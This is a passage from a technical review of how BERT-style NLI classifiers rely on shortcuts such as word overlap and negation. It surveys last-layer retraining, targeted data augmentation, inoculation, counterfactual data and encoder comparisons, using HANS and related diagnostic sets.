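The refit classifier scores 97.4%, 15 points above the rules' 82%, so it must use something else as well. Most of the rules' errors are contradictions that have the phrase in the premise. A classifier might get those right by comparing the quantities or by using another surface pattern that nobody has looked for. Either way, 82% is a fairer baseline for this test than the 51.5% that Delbari and Pilehvar got from shuffled labels.

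Template recognition is a much smaller concern for the pairs with "and true is true" added, because their sentences are as varied as those in MNLI. These pairs are therefore better evidence that a classifier can fail on vectors that contain the information it needs. But they require only the kinds of inference already found in MNLI. Whether the CLS vector represents who did what to whom, in a form that would carry over to new sentence types, remains open.

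### Last-layer retraining on balanced data

A refit can avoid templates if its examples are ordinary sentences. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take this approach, mainly with images, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their tasks is to tell water birds from land birds when nearly all the water birds appear over water. They trained a network on photographs in which the background always matched the bird. It got 38.4% right on its worst group of test images, where the bird and background conflicted, but 94% on the same kind of birds against plain grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

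Their remedy is to train the network on all the data as usual, then discard the last layer and fit a new one, by logistic regression, to a small held-out set in which the shortcut doesn't work. Because this set is small compared with the number of features, they use a penalty that drives many weights to zero, and they average ten fits on different random subsets.

For MNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues chose negation words, a different shortcut from the one HANS tests. When a hypothesis contains a word such as "no" or "never", the pair is a contradiction about 76% of the time. Grouping pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis has a negation word gives six groups, and entailments with a negation word are only about 1% of the training pairs. The held-out set contains 613 of these, so a set with 613 pairs from each group has about 3,700 pairs. They measured each model's accuracy on the group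 it handled worst.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of BERT | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 74.7 | 82.1 |
| Group DRO, which retrains the whole network to favour the worst group | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Retraining the classifier reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 16.9 points to 7.4 and lowered average accuracy by less than a point. So the last layer accounted for much, but not all, of the damage from the negation shortcut.

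*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Group DRO scores higher because training the whole network against a shortcut produces better features. The paper compared Group DRO with ordinary training after refitting the last layer of each network. On MNLI, the refit raised worst-group accuracy after ordinary training from 67.5% to 72.6%. The best Group DRO model scored 73.5% before the refit and 73.3% after it. The two methods were less than a point apart after the refit, so Group DRO's advantage came mostly from a better last layer and not from better features.

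Later work casts doubt on the idea that refitting the last layer releases knowledge hidden in the encoder. Other researchers had reported gains from refitting on held-out data with the same imbalances as the training set, which was surprising because such data should teach the same shortcut. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was long training, which can make the vectors of all examples in a class collapse towards one point. This would leave the original last layer dominated by the most common groups. Held-out examples would not collapse, so a layer fitted to them might find a fairer boundary. But when they measured the vectors on four benchmarks, including MNLI, they saw no such collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

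They then varied the balance of the training data and the held-out data separately. The refit clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When the two sets seemed to have the same imbalances, the reported gains came mostly from hidden rebalancing, such as giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong. On MNLI with its natural proportions, ordinary training on all the data was more robust than any of the refits they tried. The worst group's accuracy on MNLI also fell as the six groups approached equal size.

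In these experiments, the refitted layer has the same form as the one it replaces, a linear function of the same vector. It doesn't improve when refitted on data with MNLI's proportions, but it does when refitted on better-balanced data. The negation shortcut therefore seems to come from the training data rather than the form of the classifier. This may not be true of word overlap, because a negation word is much simpler to discount than a pattern of shared words.

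A balanced refit may also fix only part of the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise accuracy on the worst group, but the refitted model remains susceptible to the shortcut.

### What fine-tuning does to the vectors

All of these refits start from an encoder that has already been fine-tuned, so they can't show whether pretraining or MNLI training supplied the information. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by running the balanced refit on BERT's CLS vectors before and after MNLI training. The worst group scored 37.4% before training, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, and 73.8% after. The negation shortcut also became easier to read from the vector, with its worst-group score rising from 69.9% to 83.6%.

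Fine-tuning matters far more for NLI than for the bird task. The frozen CLS vector of a pretrained BERT is nearly useless for NLI. In the bird task, refitting the classifier on a network that had never seen the bird data gave a score of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after training.

However, a BERT that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after the same MNLI training and refit. Pretraining evidently supplies something that MNLI training needs and turns into a form that a linear classifier can read from the CLS vector.

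Part of that change may come from information moving within the encoder. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* found that the effect of fine-tuning depended on the encoder, the task and which vectors the probe used. One probe detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. After BERT was trained to judge grammaticality, the probe's accuracy on the CLS vectors of the upper layers rose by 4.7 points on average. When the probe used the average of all the word vectors instead, the gain was 1.5 points. The probe had done better with that average before fine-tuning, and the gains in the CLS vector were not large enough to improve on it significantly. So fine-tuning may have moved information about word order into the CLS vector without adding much to what the encoder held.

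Fine-tuning changes the geometry of the encoder's vectors in a way that could explain why a classifier fails on unfamiliar sentences. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) groups vectors into the smallest number of clusters such that each contains only one label and none overlap. On a task with 50 question types, ordinary BERT needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after it. On tasks where the labels were already separable, fine-tuning pushed their clusters further apart while largely preserving their relative positions.

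They also compared how the clusters were laid out in the training and test sets. For one small BERT, the correlation between the distances in the two sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72 on part-of-speech tagging, and from 0.82 to 0.44 on a task about preposition meanings. On the second task, fine-tuning made accuracy slightly worse. None of their five tasks was NLI, but the same process would explain the plots of HANS. Delbari and Pilehvar point out that fine-tuning trains the encoder only to separate MNLI pairs, and nothing penalizes it for moving other kinds of sentences to the wrong side of a boundary.

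## Adding a few informative training examples

A refitted classifier may succeed on HANS only because it recognizes templates. Another test uses the same pretrained encoder, classifier and training procedure, but the researcher adds a few sentence pairs to the training data for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The researcher then tests the model on kinds of sentences that the new pairs did not target.

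Pretrained BERT may already distinguish "The lawyer saw the actor" from "The actor saw the lawyer" but have had almost no need to use the distinction in MNLI. If so, a few hundred added pairs should be enough to teach it to use the distinction, and accuracy should also rise on sentences with relative clauses or prepositional phrases, which depend on the same distinction. If BERT doesn't already make the distinction, it has to learn it from the new pairs, and a few hundred sentences of one kind can't teach it much beyond that kind.

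Min and colleagues ran this test, expecting the first result under their Missed Connection Hypothesis and the second under their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis.

### Swapping subjects and objects

Their most successful recipe has three steps.

1. Use the parse trees that come with MNLI to find sentences with a subject and one object. Skip those where either is a personal pronoun or the verb is "be" or "have".
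2. Swap the subject and object, keeping the tense and correcting the verb's agreement. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection."
3. Make the original sentence the premise and the swapped one the hypothesis, and label the pair neutral.

The recipe uses only one sentence from each MNLI pair, so it would work on any text. Min and colleagues also tried keeping the original MNLI premise, making sentences passive, and shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label. They used the shuffled pairs to test whether BERT needed syntactic examples or just any examples showing that word overlap is unreliable.

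They built sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. The largest adds less than half a percent to the MNLI training set, whether measured against their figure of 297,000 pairs or the full corpus's 392,702. They trained 15 copies of BERT with each set of swaps and compared them with the 100 copies from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which were trained only on MNLI. The table gives average accuracy on HANS, where guessing gets 50%.

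| HANS pairs | MNLI only | 101 swaps added | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not entailed, overlap rule fails* | | | | |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Average of these five | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
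| *Not entailed, other rules fail* | | | | |
| Subsequence rule | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent rule | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| *Entailed, overlap rule is right* | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The shuffled pairs did not reliably change accuracy on HANS, so BERT needed examples that were informative about syntax. Luck with random seeds can't explain the improvement on swapped sentences, since even the best of the 100 unaugmented copies of BERT got only 66% of them right.

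The added pairs were all subject-object swaps, yet accuracy more than doubled on relative clauses and prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues concluded that the Missed Connection Hypothesis holds for these constructions. Accuracy on passives barely improved, so they suggested that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold there, meaning that pretraining does not give BERT a strong enough representation of passives.

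The last row of the table shows that BERT also answered "entailment" less often when that was correct, but it got better at telling the pairs apart. With MNLI alone, it answered "entailment" for 96% of the entailed overlap pairs and 72% of the others, a difference of 24 points. With 1,215 swaps added, the figures were 77% and 27%, a difference of 50 points. In the experiment that balanced word overlap in MNLI, this difference hardly changed. On pairs that test the subsequence and constituent rules, it grew by only 3 or 4 points.

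The same calculation gives an odd result for passives. After training with 1,215 swaps, BERT answered "entailment" for 67% of the passive pairs where that answer was correct and 87% of those where it was wrong. The hypothesis reverses the order of the two nouns in the entailed passive pairs and keeps it in the others. The added swaps always reversed the nouns and were always labeled neutral, so BERT may have partly learned that reversed nouns mean "not entailed". If so, BERT would fail on passives because the new examples taught it a rule that is wrong for them, whether or not it represents passives well. This rule can't explain the gains on conjunctions, where the misleading hypothesis keeps the nouns in order.

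Adding passives alone didn't help; accuracy on the misleading HANS passives was still 1% with 1,215 of them. However, Min and colleagues always put the new passive sentence in the hypothesis, whereas HANS puts it in the premise. They focused on swaps, but a mixture of 405 swaps and passives gave the best overall HANS score of any of their sets (65%, against 57% with MNLI alone). It raised accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs to 64% and kept 92% on the entailed ones.

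### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler version of the test a year earlier. They took a model already trained on MNLI and continued training it on up to 1,000 examples from a challenge set. They stopped when accuracy on MNLI's development set had not improved for five epochs, then tested the model on MNLI and on new examples from the challenge set. They distinguished three outcomes.

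- The model does well on both sets. The original training data lacked variety, and the model had no trouble with the phenomenon once it saw some examples.
- Neither score changes. The model can't adapt, which points to a weakness in the model itself.
- The MNLI score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two sets conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or one of them has cues that the other lacks.

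They applied this to five of the stress tests, using two models older than BERT: ESIM, which combines LSTMs with attention, and a decomposable attention model that ignores word order. With 100 examples, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on pairs with "and true is true" or "and false is not true" added. Neither model improved much on spelling mistakes, or on premises lengthened with five repetitions of "and true is true", although ESIM's gap on the long premises was only 2.5 points. On numerical reasoning, ESIM needed 100 examples and the other model 750 to close the whole gap, but accuracy on MNLI dropped substantially. Fifty or a hundred examples are unlikely to teach arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues traced this success to the surface regularities that are enough to solve most of the set.

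The method needs a challenge set with a reasonable mix of labels. The antonym test contains only contradictions, so a model could get every example right by always predicting contradiction. Liu and colleagues also reported the highest challenge score across learning rates, which makes gaps look easier to close.

Others have taken fast recovery as evidence that a model already had the knowledge. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) tested question-answering models on relations between word meanings. On one hard set, training on 100 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 59% to 77%, which the paper calls strong evidence of prior competence. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019), training on up to 3,000 examples raised BERT's accuracy from about 47% to 98% on simple logic and from 63% to 98% on sentences where words like "every" or "not" control the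 direction of inference. Its MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, because the researchers chose training settings that balanced accuracy on MNLI with accuracy on the new tasks.

But models that had never trained on an NLI corpus could also learn nearly all of these fragments, so a model doesn't need prior knowledge to master them after inoculation. A more informative failure was that the decomposable attention model couldn't master comparatives such as "John is taller than Mary", where word order matters, and no amount of data would fix that.

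### Testing on what the new examples leave out

In inoculation, the test examples come from the same source as the added training examples, so a model can pass by learning the peculiarities of that source. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) varied the added examples and the test examples separately. They generated sentence pairs about two phenomena from templates based on MNLI sentences, and crowdworkers supplied phrases to fill the slots. Their model was BERT trained on MNLI.

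One phenomenon was the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". In the contradictory pairs, the hypothesis drops the thing given, so that lending Italy some land becomes lending Italy. BERT initially scored 99.9% on the entailed pairs and 2.3% on the contradictions. With 4,000 added examples, accuracy on contradictions reached about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs that were not in the training examples. It carried over less well from short, simple sentences to long, complex ones, so BERT needed complex examples to do well on those.

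The other phenomenon was comparing quantities, such as "more than 7 years" and "less than 5 years". BERT improved greatly after training on 10,000 examples, which, by Liu and colleagues' interpretation, means MNLI had a blind spot. But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had probably memorized particular pairs of numbers instead of learning to compare them. The inoculation test and the transfer test therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether BERT can learn this skill.

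*Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports a similar check, in which some HANS subcases were withheld from training. BERT trained on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs covering every subcase scored about 100% on all six main categories of HANS. In five further experiments, each withholding six subcases, it scored 100% on withheld subject-object swaps, 97% on withheld prepositional phrases and 84% on withheld relative clauses where the overlap rule fails.

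BERT failed on withheld passives that were entailed, as described earlier. It also got 0% on misleading passives when the only passives in its training data were entailed.

They also tested BERT on a set of comparatives from other researchers, with different vocabulary and often absurd content. Adding the HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

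### Whether the new examples build the feature

Both fine-tuning and inoculation update the encoder as well as the classifier, so even a small set of examples might teach the encoder a new feature instead of revealing one it already had. The best way to address this concern is to give the same examples to a model that has not been pretrained, as a control.

Geiger and colleagues ran this control with their pairs that differ by one noun, such as "plants" and "flowers". BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on pairs without negation and 2.2% on pairs with it. After further training on negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs with different nouns, while its SNLI accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. A pretrained BERT trained only on the negated pairs scored 96.7%, but a BERT with random weights scored 62.3%, so pretraining must have supplied something that the examples could not, probably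 the knowledge that flowers are plants. The researchers still called this evidence weak, because a correct answer doesn't establish how the model reached it.

In a similar comparison on withheld HANS subcases, ESIM, which had no pretraining on word prediction, also got 100% on swaps, so BERT's success there is weak evidence that pretraining helped. On withheld relative clauses where the overlap rule fails, ESIM got 4% and BERT got 84%. The models differ in more than pretraining, but this gap makes it more likely that BERT's knowledge of relative clauses came from the pretrained encoder.

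Added examples may also teach a model to stop relying on its shortcut without teaching it what to use instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested this on an artificial task where they controlled every feature of the inputs, which were sequences of ten numbers. A weak feature, the presence of the number 2, accompanied the label throughout the initial training set of 200,000 sequences. The strong feature, which determined the label, ranged from easy to find (the number 1 appears somewhere) to hard (the same number appears twice in a row). They measured difficulty by description length, Voita and Titov's measure of accessibility.

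They then added two kinds of counterexample. The first had the weak feature without the strong one, like a HANS pair that shares its words but isn't an entailment. The second had the strong feature without the weak one, like an entailment with little word overlap. The first kind greatly improved accuracy on sequences with only the weak feature but had no significant effect on those with only the strong feature. When the strong feature was easy, the model learned to rely on it even with 10,000 ordinary examples for every counterexample. When it was hard, the model could abandon the weak feature without adopting the strong one, even with as many counterexamples as ordinary examples. When counterexamples made up 1% of the data or less, the model often just switched to another superficial rule.

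Min and colleagues' sets fall below that 1%, and all their examples are of the first kind. The 19-point fall on entailed overlap pairs looks like the result of a model relying less on its shortcut. But Jha and colleagues trained a small LSTM from scratch and said it was unclear whether large pretrained models would behave the same way. Pretraining could help by making strong features easier to extract. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and others later found that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the amount of evidence fine-tuning provides for it predict how much it influences a model's decisions. So whether a few hundred examples are enough depends on how extractable the feature is, and a failure may mean only that the feature is harder to extract than the shortcut.

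A model can stop relying on a shortcut and still encode the feature behind it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that balancing the training data does not necessarily remove features such as word overlap from a model's vectors. This suggests that added data may work mainly by changing how a model uses its features.

The labels of the added examples are another weak point. Min and colleagues assumed that swapping subject and object always makes a sentence neutral, but "the buyer met the seller" presumably entails "the seller met the buyer." Some of their sentences are also nonsense, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage." They point out that accuracy on MNLI did not fall, but this is only partly reassuring because few MNLI pairs swap a subject and object, so learning the wrong rule for such pairs would barely affect accuracy. Still, random label errors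 should make the correct rule harder to learn, so they are unlikely to have produced the gains on HANS.

### Edited and machine-written examples

If a few targeted examples can fix a shortcut, editing existing examples just enough to change their labels might improve NLI data more generally. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit SNLI pairs this way to create counterfactually augmented data.

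*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on 8,300 of these pairs (1,700 originals and their edited versions), on the 1,700 originals alone, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edited pairs improved accuracy on MNLI over the originals alone, but did no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. Results were similar on most categories of the GLUE diagnostic set and the stress tests. On pairs with "and false is not true" added, the model trained on edited data did worse than both others. The models scored below 3% on HANS, presumably on the pairs where its rules fail, so the paper leaves HANS out of its detailed results.

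Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If every edit changes "eating" to "drinking" and leaves "two children" alone, "two children" occurs equally often with both labels, and the model learns that number words don't matter. For a simplified linear model, they calculated that edits covering less than about 77% of the genuine signal lead to worse performance than no edits.

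Their experiments with RoBERTa support this. They trained it on 1,400 SNLI pairs, half originals and half edits of one type. After training on edits that insert words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary pairs. But it scored lower than with ordinary pairs on edits that replace a word (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and on edits involving negation (55.0% vs. 69.3%). Training sets of the same size with more types of edit led to better accuracy on MNLI. The crowdsourced edits also made the word-overlap and negation shortcuts more predictive.

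These results seem to conflict with the transfer that Min and colleagues found, but the training mixtures were very different. Half of Joshi and He's training pairs were edits, so the edits could make other useful features look irrelevant. Min and colleagues' swaps were a fraction of a percent of the data, and those features still helped predict the labels in the rest of MNLI. However, even a small set of altered examples can lower accuracy on other data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) continued training RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables, which improved its accuracy on such examples but reduced it on the original test sets.

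Language models can now write the edits cheaply, but the same questions apply. *SALAD* (2025) generates NLI counterfactuals that turn entailment into contradiction and vice versa, leaving out neutral. Swapping a subject and object usually produces a neutral pair, so such data would not include the kind of example that helped most on HANS. *iFlip* (2026) compares a model trained on original data with one trained on the same data plus counterfactuals. Without a third model trained on an equal number of extra ordinary examples, which Huang and colleagues included, this comparison can't separate the benefit of the edits from that of more data. On XNLI, a multilingual NLI set, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that counterfactual data consistently made models less robust in English, though counterfactuals in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

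Machine-written data does not have to target a weakness. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained one copy of Llama 2, a generative model with 7 billion weights, to write MNLI-style pairs. They then further trained another copy, fitted with a classification head, on up to 73,080 of these pairs. They expected the synthetic pairs to strengthen the overlap shortcut. Pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise were more than twice as common in the synthetic data as in MNLI, but almost the same share of them were labelled entailment (92% and 90%).

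The extra pairs did not reliably raise or lower accuracy on HANS, and additional pairs from MNLI itself usually helped more or hurt less. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that all the entailments, and no other pairs, followed the overlap rule, accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs fell towards zero.

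## Changing the encoder while the task stays fixed

Instead of adding training examples, an experiment can swap in a differently pretrained encoder and keep the training set, classifier and training settings fixed. If diagnostic scores don't change, that suggests the problem lies in MNLI or the classifier. If they rise, the new encoder may supply a feature the old one lacked, or it may only make an existing feature easier to find. In the second case, the few MNLI pairs that require the feature are enough for the classifier to find it in the new encoder, but with the old one it might need ten times as many.

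The refitting experiments on HANS favour the second account for some encoders, because DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally separable even though their scores were very different.

Replacing one encoder with another usually changes several things at once, as the step from ELMo to BERT did. Researchers therefore began pretraining their own encoders so that they could change one thing at a time.

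### Seven pretraining tasks, one architecture

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, compared seven pretraining tasks on a single architecture, a two-layer LSTM that reads ELMo's context-free word vectors in both directions. They trained one copy on each task:

- predicting the next or previous word (30.3 million examples)
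- generating the following sentence of a text (4 million)
- translating English into German (3.4 million)
- matching captions to images (592,000)
- NLI, using MNLI (393,000)
- choosing the connective, such as "because" or "so", that joins two clauses (151,000)
- labelling each word with a detailed grammatical category (38,000)

They then froze each encoder, trained the same attention classifier on top of it using MNLI, and tested the result on five new NLI sets without further training. Each set focuses on one kind of function word, such as "from", "not" or "more", which determine much of a sentence's logic. The researchers took MNLI pairs and swapped a preposition or an antonym, or added a negation. Three crowdworkers relabelled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" entails that his head tore free *from* a single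 jerk, but not that it tore free *without* one.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages in the last row weight the five sets equally.

| Set | Most common label | Untrained encoder | Word prediction | NLI | BERT, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 37 | 46 | 45 | 50 | 52 | 77 |
| Negation | 40 | 55 | 53 | 59 | 65 | 80 |
| Comparatives | 49 | 48 | 55 | 53 | 74 | 85 |
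| Quantifiers | 48 | 62 | 60 | 65 | 78 | 87 |
| Spatial words | 46 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 76 | 86 |
| Average | 44 | 53 | 53 | 58 | 69 | 83 |

Predicting words, the objective behind ELMo and BERT, gave the frozen encoder almost no advantage over random weights. The best of the seven objectives was NLI on MNLI, which is more training on the target task. The encoders trained on captions or on generating the next sentence did worse on spatial words than the untrained encoder, each scoring 40% against its 54%. These differences are only roughly reliable, because each set has about 300 pairs and so a sampling error of about 3 points.

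Kim and colleagues nevertheless concluded that word prediction was the best objective overall, because of its results on four other sets, which test whether a single sentence is acceptable. The word-prediction encoder averaged 68% on those sets and the untrained one 54%. The classifiers for those four sets learned from around 400 examples of the kind they were tested on, whereas the NLI classifier had seen only MNLI. So the same frozen encoder beat random weights when its classifier had relevant examples, but did no better than them when its classifier had only MNLI. The unused-feature explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it, since the two groups of sets also cover different words, and judging one sentence is simpler than comparing two.

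In one case, pretraining on image captions seems not to have taught the encoder one sense of a word. "Below" can describe a position or a quantity, as in incomes below a threshold. The caption encoder and the NLI encoder each got 7 of 11 positional uses right, but of the 6 abstract uses, the caption encoder got none right and the NLI encoder got 3. The numbers are tiny, but the result is plausible because an encoder would be unlikely to learn the abstract sense from pictures.

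BERT's lead in the table comes from a less controlled comparison, because Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT but kept the other encoders frozen. Fine-tuning could also lower scores. On the acceptability sets for question words and for "the" and "a", BERT scored 50% and 52%, no better than guessing, while the frozen word-prediction encoder scored 67% and 72%. BERT was also pretrained to predict words, so it probably already encoded when to use "the". Its low scores more likely came from adjusting 110 million weights with 400 examples. A low score after swapping encoders can therefore come from the training recipe.

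### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained twelve RoBERTa-type models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They wanted to separate two abilities that a diagnostic score mixes together: representing a linguistic feature, and preferring it to a superficial one when both fit the training data.

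Their tasks were simpler than NLI, since a model only had to sort single sentences into two classes. Four linguistic features could define the classes, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. The tasks also used five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or is in title case. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gave twenty tasks, and each task had three stages.

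1. In the control stage, only one feature predicted the label. A model that succeeded on sentences from new templates represented that feature.
2. In the ambiguous stage, the linguistic and the surface feature always occurred together in training, so either could explain the labels. The test sentences set the two against each other.
3. In the inoculation stage, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 or so training sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature predicted the label.

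They scored preference by correlating the model's answers with the linguistic label on the conflicting test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface one.

Most models passed most of the controls, even with little pretraining. The exceptions were recognizing adjectives and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep", where models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly. Models needed far more text to develop the preference.

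| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way with none |

Even the largest model often relied on the surface feature when the training data were fully ambiguous. The result also depended on the surface feature. Few of the models relied on sentence length, but nearly all relied on capitalization.

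For these features, a model can represent something long before it tends to use it. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining contributes to this tendency mainly by teaching a model which features matter, rather than how to extract them. But the models differed in more than the amount of text. Those trained on more text were also larger, and the public RoBERTa was trained on news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books.

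The researchers also tried a task that required spotting sentences with a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", but dropped it because only the model trained on 30 billion words could solve even the unambiguous version. BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion words, so it probably lacked a usable feature for antonyms. Some of the failures on the antonym stress test may therefore come from the encoder.

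Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, evaluated the same models with edge probing and other methods. About 20 million words of pretraining data produced 90% of the improvement that the probes measured between an untrained model and the best one. But on most of the five SuperGLUE tasks tested, two of which were forms of NLI, scores rose fastest beyond a billion words and had not levelled off at 30 billion.

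Zhang and colleagues inferred that the later gains come from skills other than grammar, especially common sense. Performance on the one probing task that depends on common sense improved noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. This missing-feature account fits the results on the GLUE diagnostic set, where BERT improved least on world knowledge. But the SuperGLUE curves would look the same if extra text had mainly taught the models to prefer features they already represented. Extra text may well do both, adding knowledge and teaching the models to prefer features of sentence structure they already represented.

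### Extractability against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict from two quantities which of two competing features a fine-tuned model will use. The target feature always determines the label. The spurious feature, or shortcut, usually accompanies it in training but can occur without it.

The first is relative extractability. They trained the whole encoder to detect each feature separately and measured the description length in bits, as in the probing work, so that a feature the model learns quickly has a short length. Then they took the ratio

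relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(target)

where MDL stands for minimum description length. Above 1, the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. The second quantity is the evidence against the shortcut, meaning the share of training examples in which the shortcut occurs without the target.

The researchers generated twenty sets of English sentences from templates, each with its own pair of features, and fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and a simpler LSTM to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. T5 and GPT-2 are Transformers that generate text, but here they received a classifier like the other models. Training started with 2,000 sentences in which the two features always agreed, and they then introduced counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50%.

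In one group of tasks, the target was subject-verb agreement. "The piano teacher of the lawyers wounds the handyman" is correct because "wounds" agrees with "teacher". One shortcut was agreement with the nearest noun, here "lawyers". Another was an opening word, such as "often", that appeared only in grammatical training sentences. The description lengths measured for BERT and GPT-2 provide a worked example.

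| Shortcut | Encoder | Bits for shortcut | Bits for agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | BERT | 305 | 113 | 2.70 |
| Nearest noun | GPT-2 | 348 | 463 | 0.75 |
| Opening word | BERT | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |
| Opening word | GPT-2 | 14 | 629 | 0.02 |

A rough calculation, which goes beyond the study itself, illustrates how the bits and the counterexamples could trade off. Suppose a model adopts whichever rule gives the shorter total message: the bits for the rule, plus 10 bits for every training label that contradicts it. (Ten bits is the cost of a label to which the model gave a probability of about one in a thousand.) Agreement has no exceptions, so it wins once the number of counterexamples exceeds

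(bits for agreement − bits for shortcut) / 10

To learn agreement instead of a rule based on the opening word, BERT needs (150 − 12) / 10, or about 14, counterexamples, which is 0.7% of 2,000 sentences. GPT-2 needs (629 − 14) / 10, or about 62, which is 3.1%. When the competing rule is based on the nearest noun, GPT-2 needs 12 counterexamples and BERT needs none, because agreement is already the easier rule for BERT.

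The experiments followed the same general pattern. Models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples when the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, but needed many when it was much harder. Across the twenty pairs, the rank correlation between relative extractability and average test performance was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. For the LSTM, in which only the word vectors were pretrained, it was 0.14.

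The ratio is not always the best predictor. For T5, the description length of the target alone correlated with performance at −0.91, more strongly than the ratio did. Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown the link to be causal. Each of their tasks had one shortcut and one perfect target, whereas NLI involves many shortcuts and a target made up of many features.

If the account carries over to NLI, the missing-feature and unused-feature explanations are two ends of one scale. The study included only features that a model could learn to detect on their own with at least 90% accuracy, so none was strictly missing. Yet GPT-2 would need over four times as many counterexamples as BERT before it stopped relying on the opening word. A feature that takes a few more bits to extract than the shortcut will look unused, because a handful of examples is enough to make the model use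 it, while one that takes thousands more will look missing, because no realistic training set contains enough counterexamples. Better pretraining makes the feature easier to extract and better data make the shortcut less reliable, so either can fix the same failure.

This is also why a higher score after an encoder swap doesn't show that the original encoder couldn't represent the relevant feature. The calculation above predicts that, with 30 counterexamples, BERT would follow agreement and GPT-2 would follow the opening word, even though both can represent agreement.

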